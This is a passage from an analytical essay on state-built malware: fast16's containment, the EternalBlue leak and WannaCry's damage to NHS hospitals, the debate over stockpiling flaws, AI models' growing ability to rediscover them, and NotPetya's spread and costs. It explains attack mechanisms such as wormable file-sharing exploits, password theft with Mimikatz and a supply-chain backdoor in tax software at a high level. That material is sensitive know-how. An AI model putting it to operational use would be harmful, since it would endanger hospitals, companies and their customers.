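The case for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright points to the timing, the access the makers needed and the focus on uranium, but does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) later reviewed recent Iranian studies and found many that probably broke the 2015 nuclear deal's ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices, though these provide little evidence about 2005. American intelligence assessed that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, whereas Israeli and German agencies believed that it resumed in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued at a much reduced scale, with computer simulations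 in place of physical tests. If so, falsified simulations would have done more damage than at any other time, but the case for Iran is weaker if the work had stopped.

Sources also disagree about whether fast16 came before Stuxnet, mainly because they date Stuxnet from different events. SentinelOne puts fast16 at least five years earlier, which is right if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. Symantec puts the gap at about two years, dating Stuxnet from its first activity in 2007. Zetter calls the two tools contemporaries because Stuxnet's makers registered web addresses for it in November 2005, less than three months after the date on fast16's main program. Zetter's comparison is the most useful for judging how careful the attackers were. If the same governments built both tools, they were preparing a contained worm at nearly the same time as one that later spread around the world,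 so the difference probably reflects how each had to reach its target rather than a loss of caution over the years.

### How strong the evidence of containment is

Researchers have no infection count for fast16 because they have nothing like Stuxnet's web traffic or infection log. SentinelOne found only a small reporting component that passed the names of new network connections to another program on the same computer. The evidence that fast16 stayed contained is therefore its design, the single known sample and the lack of reports from outside victims.

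Only one sample of fast16 is known, which is some evidence that it did not spread widely. Researchers had thousands of samples of Stuxnet within months of its discovery. A worm that had reached thousands of organisations would probably have left more than one copy in the large archives that security companies keep, even if nobody recognised it at the time. SentinelOne published patterns that others could use to search for fast16, but a month later Zetter still knew of only one sample.

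The lack of known outside victims is weaker evidence. Years after someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, only one of those programs flagged it, and with limited confidence. Because fast16 avoided computers with common security products, the ones it did infect were among the least likely to detect it. Unintended victims would have noticed nothing, since the payload would have stayed inactive. Even the intended victims may never have found it. According to Antiy, Iran's investigations after Stuxnet did not. fast16 probably never spread worldwide, but it could have infected a few connected organisations undetected. Contained tools are also the hardest to discover, so there may be others like it.

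The date of the upload is also disputed. The Hacker News (2026) gives 8 October 2016 and Antiy gives 2016, while Zetter gives October 2017 and suggests that someone from the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file. The earlier date seems more likely, because SentinelOne wrote in April 2026 that the upload had happened nearly a decade before. In that case, the uploader had the file months before the leak made fast16's name public. The uploader could have been a victim, someone who had stolen the file, or a researcher, and only an upload by a victim would be evidence of where fast16 had spread.

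The sample contains little that others could reuse. The known version spread through Windows's ordinary file-sharing and administration features, helped by weak passwords, and the published analyses describe no exploit comparable to the one Stuxnet used against a flaw in Windows shortcut files. The driver does not run on Windows 7 or later, and its rules fit software from around 2005. The method is much less dated, and SentinelOne sees fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work in fields such as physics, cryptography and nuclear research. Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists.

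## EternalBlue: an American exploit stolen, published and reused

The Shadow Brokers, the group whose leak revealed fast16's name, also published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. The NSA had reportedly used it for about five years to get into computers and collect intelligence. EternalBlue only gave access and did no damage of its own, so it was not sabotage malware. But others built worms on it, including WannaCry, which locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world in May 2017.

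### Why EternalBlue suited a worm

EternalBlue used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. A computer with file sharing turned on accepts requests from other machines, and a malformed request could make it run the sender's code without the user doing anything. File sharing was often on by default, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

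EternalBlue let a worm move from machine to machine by itself, whereas Stuxnet's shortcut exploit needed somebody to open a folder. The worm's spread therefore depended mainly on how many unpatched computers it could reach. In a hospital with hundreds of computers on one network, a single infected machine could infect all the unpatched ones.

The NSA apparently chose its targets one at a time. In the leaked program for launching the agency's exploits, an operator had to enter the address of the computer to attack (Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues, 2018, *EternalBlue*). This step limited the attack to chosen computers, as a target check does in a worm. Anyone who stole the exploit could drop the step and let a worm attack every address it found.

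### From patch to outbreak in 59 days

The Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA files in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. The NSA reportedly learned of the theft and warned Microsoft but not the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. On 14 March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw EternalBlue exploited, covering every version of Windows it still supported.

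The group published EternalBlue 31 days later, on 14 April. It was one of 30 exploits in the leak, 12 of them for Windows. The leak also included the program for launching the exploits, so attackers could use them without understanding the flaws. Two of the Windows exploits relied on network flaws that Stuxnet had also used, and that Microsoft had patched in 2008 and 2010. The NSA had presumably kept these two exploits because enough computers still lacked the patches.

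The leak also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor (a program that lets an attacker return to a computer after breaking in), and EternalBlue was soon used to install it. Check Point Research saw the first large wave of installations on 21 April and reported that DoublePulsar was on more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry appeared. Other counts from those weeks were much lower. A scan finds only machines online and reachable when it runs, so counts taken on different days can differ a lot. It is unknown whether one attacker or several installed the backdoor.

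WannaCry struck on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, and it spread as a worm. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, estimated in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kulkarni and colleagues give more than 230,000 in over 150 countries, and SC Magazine reported more than 300,000. Even the lowest figure is about twice Symantec's count for Stuxnet, which took months to spread to that smaller number. WannaCry's payload had no target check, so it ran almost everywhere the worm arrived.

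The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the following year. North Korea denied involvement. If the attribution is right, North Korea used an American spying tool in an attack within a month of the tool's publication.

A security researcher stopped the worst of the outbreak on its first evening. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address, so the researcher registered it, and copies of the worm that could reach it then shut down. The reason for this "kill switch" is uncertain. The switch worked far better than Stuxnet's stop date, but it depended on an outsider noticing the address. On 13 May Microsoft also issued emergency patches for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

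### What WannaCry cost England's hospitals

The best evidence on the harm WannaCry did comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), which was not a specific target. According to the National Audit Office, WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. It locked devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, for example because they shut down their email as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, 595 of them family doctors' practices.

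A count of infected computers leaves out the 46 trusts and any organisation that lost access to records because it shared a system with an infected trust. The health department did not know how many organisations had lost access this way. Emergency departments at five trusts had to send some patients elsewhere.

NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that more than 19,000 were cancelled in total. It reached the estimate by adding the follow-up appointments that would normally have come after the first appointments it knew about.

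*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) measured the attack's effect using national records of hospital activity between April and June 2017. It compared infected trusts with uninfected ones and checked whether the gap between them changed during the week of the attack. Total admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 per cent, planned admissions by 9 per cent and emergency admissions by 4 per cent. Visits to their emergency departments also fell by 6 per cent. The study estimated that about 13,500 outpatient appointments were cancelled, fewer than the earlier estimate, partly because it counted only infected trusts. Activity across all trusts was about normal for the time of year.

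Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but their margin of error was about 0.1 deaths per trust per day in either direction, so they could have missed about 20 extra deaths over the week. The figures also leave out patients who died later or whose condition worsened while they waited. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were urgent ones for patients with possible cancer.

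The study valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The health department estimated £19 million in lost output, plus about £73 million for technical work to recover data and restore systems. Its figure for lost output is higher because it assumed that WannaCry had disrupted 1 per cent of all NHS services, including family doctors, while the study measured changes in hospitals alone. If the department's estimate is roughly right, the repairs cost several times as much as the lost care.

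Most of this was avoidable. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available, and only a minority ran the obsolete Windows XP. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had issued alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but could not force them to. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Even unpatched organisations could have kept the worm out with stricter settings on the firewalls that filter traffic from the internet.

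The kill switch probably spared many others. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in two regions where the worm arrived early on 12 May. NHS bodies later identified another 92 organisations whose computers contacted the kill-switch address between 15 May and mid-September. Some were probably only doing security checks, but others may have caught the worm after the switch made it harmless.

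### Who else used the leaked tools

EternalRocks, a worm that combined several of the leaked exploits with DoublePulsar, appeared on 18 May, six days after WannaCry. It was meant to gain control of computers for later attacks. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine covered in the next section, came in June, and the ransomware BadRabbit followed in October.

Other criminals used the leaked exploits to make victims' computers do the calculations that earn cryptocurrency. Kulkarni and colleagues list three such campaigns: Adylkuzz, Zealot and WannaMine. A victim might notice only a slower machine and a higher electricity bill, so these infections can last longer than ransomware, which attackers have to reveal in order to get paid.

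Within about a year, attackers had attached the NSA's exploits to payloads for ransom, destruction and cryptocurrency mining. They could use the exploits without sharing the NSA's original targets or purposes. After WannaCry, the Shadow Brokers announced a monthly subscription to their collection, promising exploits for web browsers and Windows 10, and stolen data from banks and from North Korea's missile programme.

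### Should the NSA have told Microsoft sooner?

A government that finds a flaw in common software can use it or report it to the software's maker, but reporting it usually means giving it up. In the United States, agencies weigh this choice together in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They compare the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement with the risk to everyone who runs the software, including the government itself.

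Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained two days after the outbreak began that government agencies were "stockpiling" flaws and then failing to protect them (Fortune, 2017). He compared the leak to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Smith had an obvious interest in shifting blame from the company that wrote the faulty code, but the dates partly support his complaint. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it began using it, owners would have had about five years to install the patch instead of 59 days. Many of the NHS's Windows 7 computers would probably have had it by the time of the outbreak, though poorly maintained machines might still have lacked it, as happened with the patch for Stuxnet's shortcut flaw.

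Unnamed NSA officials defended the agency's use of EternalBlue as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence, SC Magazine reported, citing the Washington Post. A former official told the Post that the intelligence it produced was "unreal". But some of the agency's staff had wanted to tell Microsoft about the exploit because it was so powerful, and a former employee feared that a target who discovered it could turn it against the entire Department of Defense.

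The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest if nobody else is likely to find it. Disclosure would then deprive the agency of a source of intelligence while protecting the public only from an unlikely attack. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if others rarely find the same flaws and the flaws last long enough, an honest review would rarely lead to disclosure. It also noted that disclosure wastes the work that went into an exploit and may reveal how an agency operates. But the argument depends on how often others find the same flaws, which hardly anyone had tried to measure before 2017.

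### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies that year tried to measure the rate of rediscovery, or how often a second party independently finds a flaw that somebody already knows about. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the research institute RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that it did not name. RAND thought the exploits resembled what a capable state might hold. The study estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. An exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

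Herr, Schneier and Morris found higher rates in *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before it became public. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL had only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month.

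These are the revised figures. In the July 2017 version, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the NSA kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicate reports by Google's testing software, or by the same person. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, and the revised version dropped the estimate about the NSA.

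Much of the remaining gap comes from what the studies counted. RAND's exploits were selected for use in real operations, so the flaws behind them may have been harder to find than an ordinary flaw reported to Google. More serious flaws may also be rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd, which pays researchers to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one level down. This suggests the higher rates overstate the risk of rediscovery for an intelligence agency's best exploits.

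Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. RAND counted a flaw as found by others only once it became public, so its count excludes secret discoveries by foreign agencies, the overlap that matters most for the VEP. Herr and colleagues could see only rediscoveries made before a flaw became public, because few people report a flaw that is already known. They also missed discoveries by criminals, who do not report them. Neither study can be used to calculate the rediscovery rate for the NSA's actual stockpile.

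Even the low rate adds up over the five years that the NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7 per cent every year, the chance that somebody finds the flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25 per cent. At 12.7 per cent a year, it is about 50 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant, especially if most rediscoveries come early.

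Ablon and Bogart give arguments for and against keeping flaws secret. Few rediscoveries might mean that flaws are very hard to find, in which case a secret flaw is fairly safe. Or there may be so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case patching one gives little protection because attackers can find another. Both possibilities favour secrecy. The argument against it is that even a small chance of rediscovery may be unacceptable if the result could be as serious as an attack on hospitals. That argument is strongest for flaws like EternalBlue's, which let a worm spread through ordinary office computers.

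Neither rate covers theft, which is how others got EternalBlue. Rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time, but a theft can expose an agency's whole collection, including flaws nobody else would have found. At least one foreign group was using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The VEP would therefore have to consider both how hard a flaw is to find and how well the agency can guard the exploit.

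### AI makes old flaws easier to find

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching, with help from automated testing tools. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used a decade of public records to examine how AI had changed this. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were rated high or critical. Reports of serious flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code also became several times more common. According to the review, the usual practice of giving a software maker about 90 days to prepare a patch assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

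The increase in old flaws being found is bad for anyone who stockpiles them. The long average lifetimes in RAND's data suggest that an agency's stockpile contains many flaws that human searchers have overlooked for years, and these may now be coming to light. The leading laboratories' models are also no longer the only ones that can find flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that, within months, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could find and confirm flaws without human help at a comparable level.

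*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven AI models on the core of Windows, the part that contained the flaw EternalBlue exploited. The models had to find flaws in compiled code without being told where to look. The best model found 116 distinct flaws, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. One of the open-weight models cost about 11 dollars to run per flaw found.

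More discoveries do not necessarily mean more rediscoveries, though, because if software contains enough flaws, two searchers can each find hundreds without finding the same ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested this more directly by giving AI models the source files in which other AI systems had already found flaws. The models could find most of the flaws again, but no single run found them all. Repeated runs helped, and splitting the same number of runs among different models helped more, because each model missed different flaws. Of the 11 flaws that every model missed, nine were in programs written in C, an older language common in operating systems. A state's exploits for such systems may therefore be harder to rediscover than the overall result suggests.

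*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) found less overlap. It tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected partners after the model found thousands of serious flaws. When given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger models have appeared since the paper came out in May 2026. Still, the results show that access to one AI model did not guarantee finding a flaw that another had found.

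People who receive reports of flaws have seen more overlap. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026) wrote that the software company Red Hat was getting reports of the same flaw from independent groups using AI before the flaw was public. He was supporting another participant's view that people should treat any flaw found by AI as already publicly known. Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which provides Windows-style file sharing on other operating systems, estimated in the same discussion that his project received more than one report for "maybe a third" of valid security flaws.

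A third is well above the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found, but it is one developer's impression of one program. Several groups running the same AI model with similar instructions are also less independent than several people working alone. Another participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project without hearing that any was a duplicate. The evidence probably supports a higher rate than in 2017 for flaws that current AI models can find, but not yet a specific number. It is less informative about the hard-to-find flaws that agencies value most.

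A higher rate strengthens the case for reporting flaws to software makers, since an agency that keeps a flaw secret is more likely to be sharing it unknowingly with a rival or a criminal. Reporting a flaw may also be a smaller loss to the agency than it used to be, because AI can help it find a replacement. But if replacements are easy to find, each patch protects the public less, unless software makers eventually run out of flaws to fix. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had checked its code for years.

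AI also helps attackers turn patches into exploits, which Bagnall argued makes it more important for everyone to install a patch at the same time. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks, so attackers do not yet seem to have taken full advantage of AI.

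## NotPetya: an attack on Ukraine that damaged companies worldwide

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, a worm called NotPetya began making computers unusable across Ukraine. It combined EternalBlue with a tool for stealing passwords, and it quickly disrupted ports, drug factories and hospitals in countries that had no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The American and British governments later concluded that the Russian military had released the worm.

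NotPetya spread to about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). That is twice Symantec's count for Stuxnet and close to the lowest estimate for WannaCry. Stuxnet's payload stayed inactive on nearly every machine it reached, but NotPetya's destroyed data wherever it could run, so the harm to bystanders went far beyond the work of removing it.

### How it got in, spread and destroyed data

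The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, reports that about a million businesses had the program, or 80 per cent of those in Ukraine. The attackers reportedly stole a password from an employee of the program's maker, the Ukrainian firm Intellect Service, and exploited a server that the firm had not updated in four years. They then hid backdoors in updates to M.E.Doc. Customers installed these updates as usual, and on 27 June the attackers used the backdoors to deliver NotPetya. This supply-chain attack let them reach much of the Ukrainian economy by breaking into only one small company.

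NotPetya could spread from the first computer in an office to others in two ways. One was to use EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit against computers without Microsoft's patch. The patch had been available for 105 days when NotPetya struck, and WannaCry had given everyone a good reason to install it. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, notes that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their other software.

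NotPetya could also log in to other computers with stolen passwords. Windows kept users' passwords in memory so that they did not have to keep typing them. It encrypted the passwords but stored the key as well. In 2011 a French programmer, Benjamin Delpy, wrote a tool called Mimikatz to show that an intruder could recover the passwords. Microsoft initially dismissed the problem, arguing that an intruder who could read that part of the memory must already have stolen a user's login details. But an intruder with one user's details could use Mimikatz to get those of everyone else whose passwords were in the same machine's memory.

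NotPetya could still infect patched computers, because the patch blocked the EternalBlue exploit but not logins with valid passwords. Suppose a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 computers. If an administrator has recently logged in to the unpatched one, NotPetya can break into it, steal the administrator's password and use it to enter all the others. If the administrator has logged in to the computer that runs M.E.Doc, NotPetya can spread without an exploit.

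Leaked exploits such as EternalBlue gave NotPetya more ways to spread, but Russia could have built a damaging worm without them. Crosignani and colleagues write that the ease of NotPetya's spread depended on EternalBlue, which is probably too strong, since a company could have installed every patch and still lost its whole network.

The payload made a computer unusable by encrypting data, including the index that records where each file is on the disk. It then displayed a message demanding $300 to recover the data. NotPetya resembled Petya, criminal ransomware from 2016, but the attackers had not kept track of the keys that would unlock each victim's files, so paying was useless. It was a wiper disguised as ransomware, presumably so that victims would blame criminals.

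### How company networks carried it abroad

Hardly anyone outside Ukraine had a reason to install M.E.Doc, but foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries had to file Ukrainian taxes too. Many had connected those subsidiaries to their offices in other countries, so once NotPetya infected a subsidiary, it could spread through the company's network to computers on other continents.

NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to stop by hand. At the American drug maker Merck, it infected about 10,000 computers within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes, according to the New Jersey appeals court that later heard the company's insurance case. It eventually infected more than 40,000 of the company's computers.

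Even a spread limit like fast16's would probably not have prevented this, because a multinational company's private network can cover dozens of countries.

How much a company lost depended partly on segmentation, the division of a network into parts with restricted traffic between them. The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated. Companies usually regard such incomplete integration as inefficient.

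NotPetya also crossed between companies. In Pennsylvania it struck Heritage Valley, a health system with two hospitals. Heritage Valley later sued the software company Nuance, alleging that the worm had come through a network connection between them, but the court dismissed the suit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), Heritage Valley lost its systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery, among others, for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month. Staff could not access patients' histories or laboratory records.

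### How Maersk rebuilt its network

The best-documented victim is Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity in 2017. Its losses began with one computer in Odesa that ran M.E.Doc. Maersk's own IT executives had warned about outdated operating systems, poor patching and too little network segmentation. Some of its servers still ran Windows 2000. The company had approved a budget for a more secure network but never built it, and Steinberg and colleagues note that the work did not count towards the IT executives' bonuses.

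NotPetya paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Cranes could not load or unload ships, lorries queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. Customers could not book shipments. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, and by then the worm had done most of its damage.

Maersk had backups for most of its servers, but NotPetya destroyed nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who may use which system. Each domain controller held a copy of the same data, so the others could restore it if it failed, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once.

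One survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm arrived. The local internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, where Maersk was running the recovery, so an employee took the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

Maersk used this copy to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, with up to 600 people working at the recovery centre at once. Terminals took more than a week to work more or less normally, but full recovery took nearly two months.

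Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent during the outage, because employees worked by hand, taking orders through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts. FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* quotes Maersk's annual report, which estimated the loss at $250 million to $300 million. Some of Maersk's staff reportedly suspected that this was too low, and the figure leaves out most of what the stoppage cost others. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers and their companies alone had tens of millions of dollars in unreimbursed costs.

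### How reliable are the cost estimates?

Early estimates of total losses were far too low. Fortune's *Cyber ‘Worm’ Attack Hits Global Corporate Earnings* (2017), published five weeks after the attack, reported an estimate of $850 million from Cyence, a firm that helps insurers measure cyber risk. Merck said at the time that it did not yet know its full costs. By the end of the year, the security company Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in losses reported by companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

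The journalist Andy Greenberg published a longer list in WIRED in 2018. His figures for six large victims total about $2.3 billion. Crosignani and colleagues later compiled their own figures from company filings and news reports.

| Company | Greenberg's figure | Figure in Crosignani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (drugs) | $870 million | $670 million |
| FedEx (deliveries, through its subsidiary TNT Express) | $400 million | $400 million |
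| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | $384 million | not included |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Mondelēz (food) | $188 million | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $129 million | $117 million |

These figures are fairly reliable, because listed companies have to report large losses to their investors. But they combine lost sales with repair costs, and lost sales overstate lost profit, since a company that sells less usually spends less on materials and delivery. Mondelēz International, for example, reported $84 million in extra expenses and a loss of 0.4 per cent of its revenue, or about $104 million. Together these come to $188 million, but the company's profit probably fell by less.

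Merck's total is the least certain. Merck's *Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report to American regulators, gives $260 million in lost sales for 2017 and $285 million in costs, after subtracting $45 million from insurers. The company expected to lose another $200 million in sales in 2018. It had also borrowed doses of a vaccine from a government stockpile, partly because the attack had stopped production, and this reduced its sales by a further $125 million. These items total $870 million.

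A year later Merck lowered its figure for lost sales in 2018 from $200 million to $150 million. It also recorded $125 million in sales that year for replacing the borrowed doses, so $125 million of the loss was only a delay. Both corrections reduce the total to $695 million. But in its insurance case, Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Companies have reasons to report a small loss to investors and a large one to insurers, though the two figures may also be based on different definitions.

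The best-known estimate, $10 billion for the whole attack, has the least published support. The White House statement of February 2018 referred only to "billions of dollars in damage". The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. Nobody has published the assessment's method, and it is unclear whether the figure includes the losses of companies that depended on the direct victims.

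Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker who researches cyber insurance, tried to trace the $10 billion damage estimate in a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He could account for only $4.9 billion, even though he used high figures for some victims, including about $1.7 billion for Merck and $1 billion for FedEx. He assumed that the remaining victims had lost little, because a large public company would probably have disclosed a serious loss. That reasoning is sound for public companies but does not apply to private firms, hospitals and government agencies, many of them in Ukraine.

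The estimate of Ukraine's own losses is also poorly supported. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced the usual figure of $560 million to a remark by the country's finance minister, whose "boldest assumption" was a loss of 0.5 per cent of GDP. Johansmeyer found no method behind the figure and suggested the true loss might be as low as $200 million.

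Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cited the security company ESET as saying that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. If the total damage was $10 billion, this cannot refer to financial loss, because Ukraine's share would be $8 billion, about 7 per cent of its GDP and 14 times the minister's highest assumption. ESET's figure makes more sense as a share of infections. Most of the infected computers were probably in Ukraine, while most of the financial loss fell on large companies elsewhere.

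A total of several billion dollars is therefore well supported, and $10 billion is possible but unproven.

### The losses of companies that were never infected

The company figures don't include losses passed on to customers, which Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure. They identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They then used a commercial database of almost a million trading relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies.

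The study compared how these firms' profits changed after the attack with how profits changed at similar firms that did not trade with the eight. For example, one American maker of medical equipment might ship with Maersk, and another of about the same size with its rival Evergreen. If annual profit fell from 6 to 4.5 per cent of assets at Maersk's customer and from 6 to 5.8 per cent at Evergreen's, the study would attribute the 1.3-percentage-point difference between the declines to the attack. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' profits would have changed alike without the attack. That assumption is more plausible because their profits had followed similar trends before 2017.

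The difference the study actually found was also 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 points. Profits fell by 2.9 points at customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry, while customers with at least five showed no loss. Losses were also larger when the victim sold specialised products that were hard to replace. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

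Crosignani and colleagues derived from this what they call a conservative estimate of $7.3 billion in lost profits, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims had reported. The arithmetic behind this estimate is questionable. The customers in the sample had combined assets of about $9 trillion, so a fall of 1.3 percentage points in profit relative to assets would come to well over $100 billion a year, which is implausibly large. The published figure instead matches a 1.3 per cent fall in the customers' profits, which were roughly $560 billion a year.

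The study gives good evidence that customers lost money, and that those with few alternatives lost the most, but only a rough idea of how much. It may overstate the overall loss if Maersk's customers lost orders to competitors, because those competitors gained the business. It may understate the losses if some of the firms used for comparison had suppliers that were hit by NotPetya but never disclosed it.

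Bank credit helped the customers survive. They borrowed more from credit lines they had already arranged, according to confidential data from 37 large American banks. The banks did not enlarge these lines, and they charged about 0.15 percentage points more interest because the customers now seemed riskier, although the customers were no more likely than other firms to miss payments. With this money and their own cash, the customers avoided cutting jobs or investment.

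They also changed suppliers. In the industries where the attack had hit one of their suppliers, they had formed 13 to 15 per cent more new supplier relationships within about six months than similar firms had. During 2018 they became more likely to drop the affected supplier.

The attack came while the economy was growing, which made it easier to borrow. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same three economists, warns that the damage might have been worse if NotPetya had also hit the banks that lent to the affected companies. The small effect on jobs and investment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an attack disabled lenders and their borrowers together.

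### Accident, indifference or punishment?

Crosignani and colleagues write that NotPetya spread "inadvertently" beyond its target. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate", and "indiscriminate" is also a term in the law of war. Steinberg and colleagues go further and argue that Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine.

Russia's own losses are part of the evidence that NotPetya's wider spread was an accident. The worm hit the state oil company Rosneft, the gas company Gazprom and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Russia is unlikely to have chosen these targets, so the attackers evidently did not control where the worm went.

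Even so, its spread may not have surprised the attackers. They had built a worm that stole passwords and used them on every computer it could reach, and they released it through a program that foreign companies in Ukraine also used. WannaCry had shown six weeks earlier what a worm with EternalBlue could do. These choices can explain the damage at Maersk and Merck without a programming error. At most, the attackers may not have known how closely such companies had connected their offices.

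The attackers could also have found out whom they would hit. ESET reported in July 2017 that the backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each organisation that used the program. The attackers could have used these numbers to identify the foreign companies and perhaps spare them, but they either did not check or did not mind hitting them.

The choice of M.E.Doc fits the theory that the attack was punishment for doing business in Ukraine, since the program's users were businesses that paid taxes there. Steinberg and colleagues cite American intelligence reports for their view that the attack was retaliation against those businesses. But M.E.Doc would also have been the obvious choice for an attack on Ukraine alone, because most of the country's businesses used it. The disguise as ransomware also counts against the theory, because a warning to investors would work only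 if they knew that Russia was behind the attack, although they might well have guessed. The attack came on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, which suggests that Ukrainians were the intended audience.

On the public evidence, the best explanation for the damage outside Ukraine is that the attackers were indifferent to it. They wanted to do as much damage in Ukraine as possible, and the foreign companies' offices there were probably part of the target. They seem to have accepted damage in other countries and may have welcomed some of it, but no published order or testimony shows that they planned it.

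Russia's own losses were probably tolerable. Rosneft kept its oil flowing, and none of the known Russian victims reported serious disruption. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Johansmeyer estimates Russia's losses at about $245 million, but his calculation is little better than a guess. He applies Western companies' losses, as a share of revenue, to Rosneft and Sberbank, then takes 20 per cent of the result because neither had to stop its main business. He admits that any such fraction would seem arbitrary. He also treats Merck's $260 million as its whole loss after insurance, when it was only one year's lost sales.

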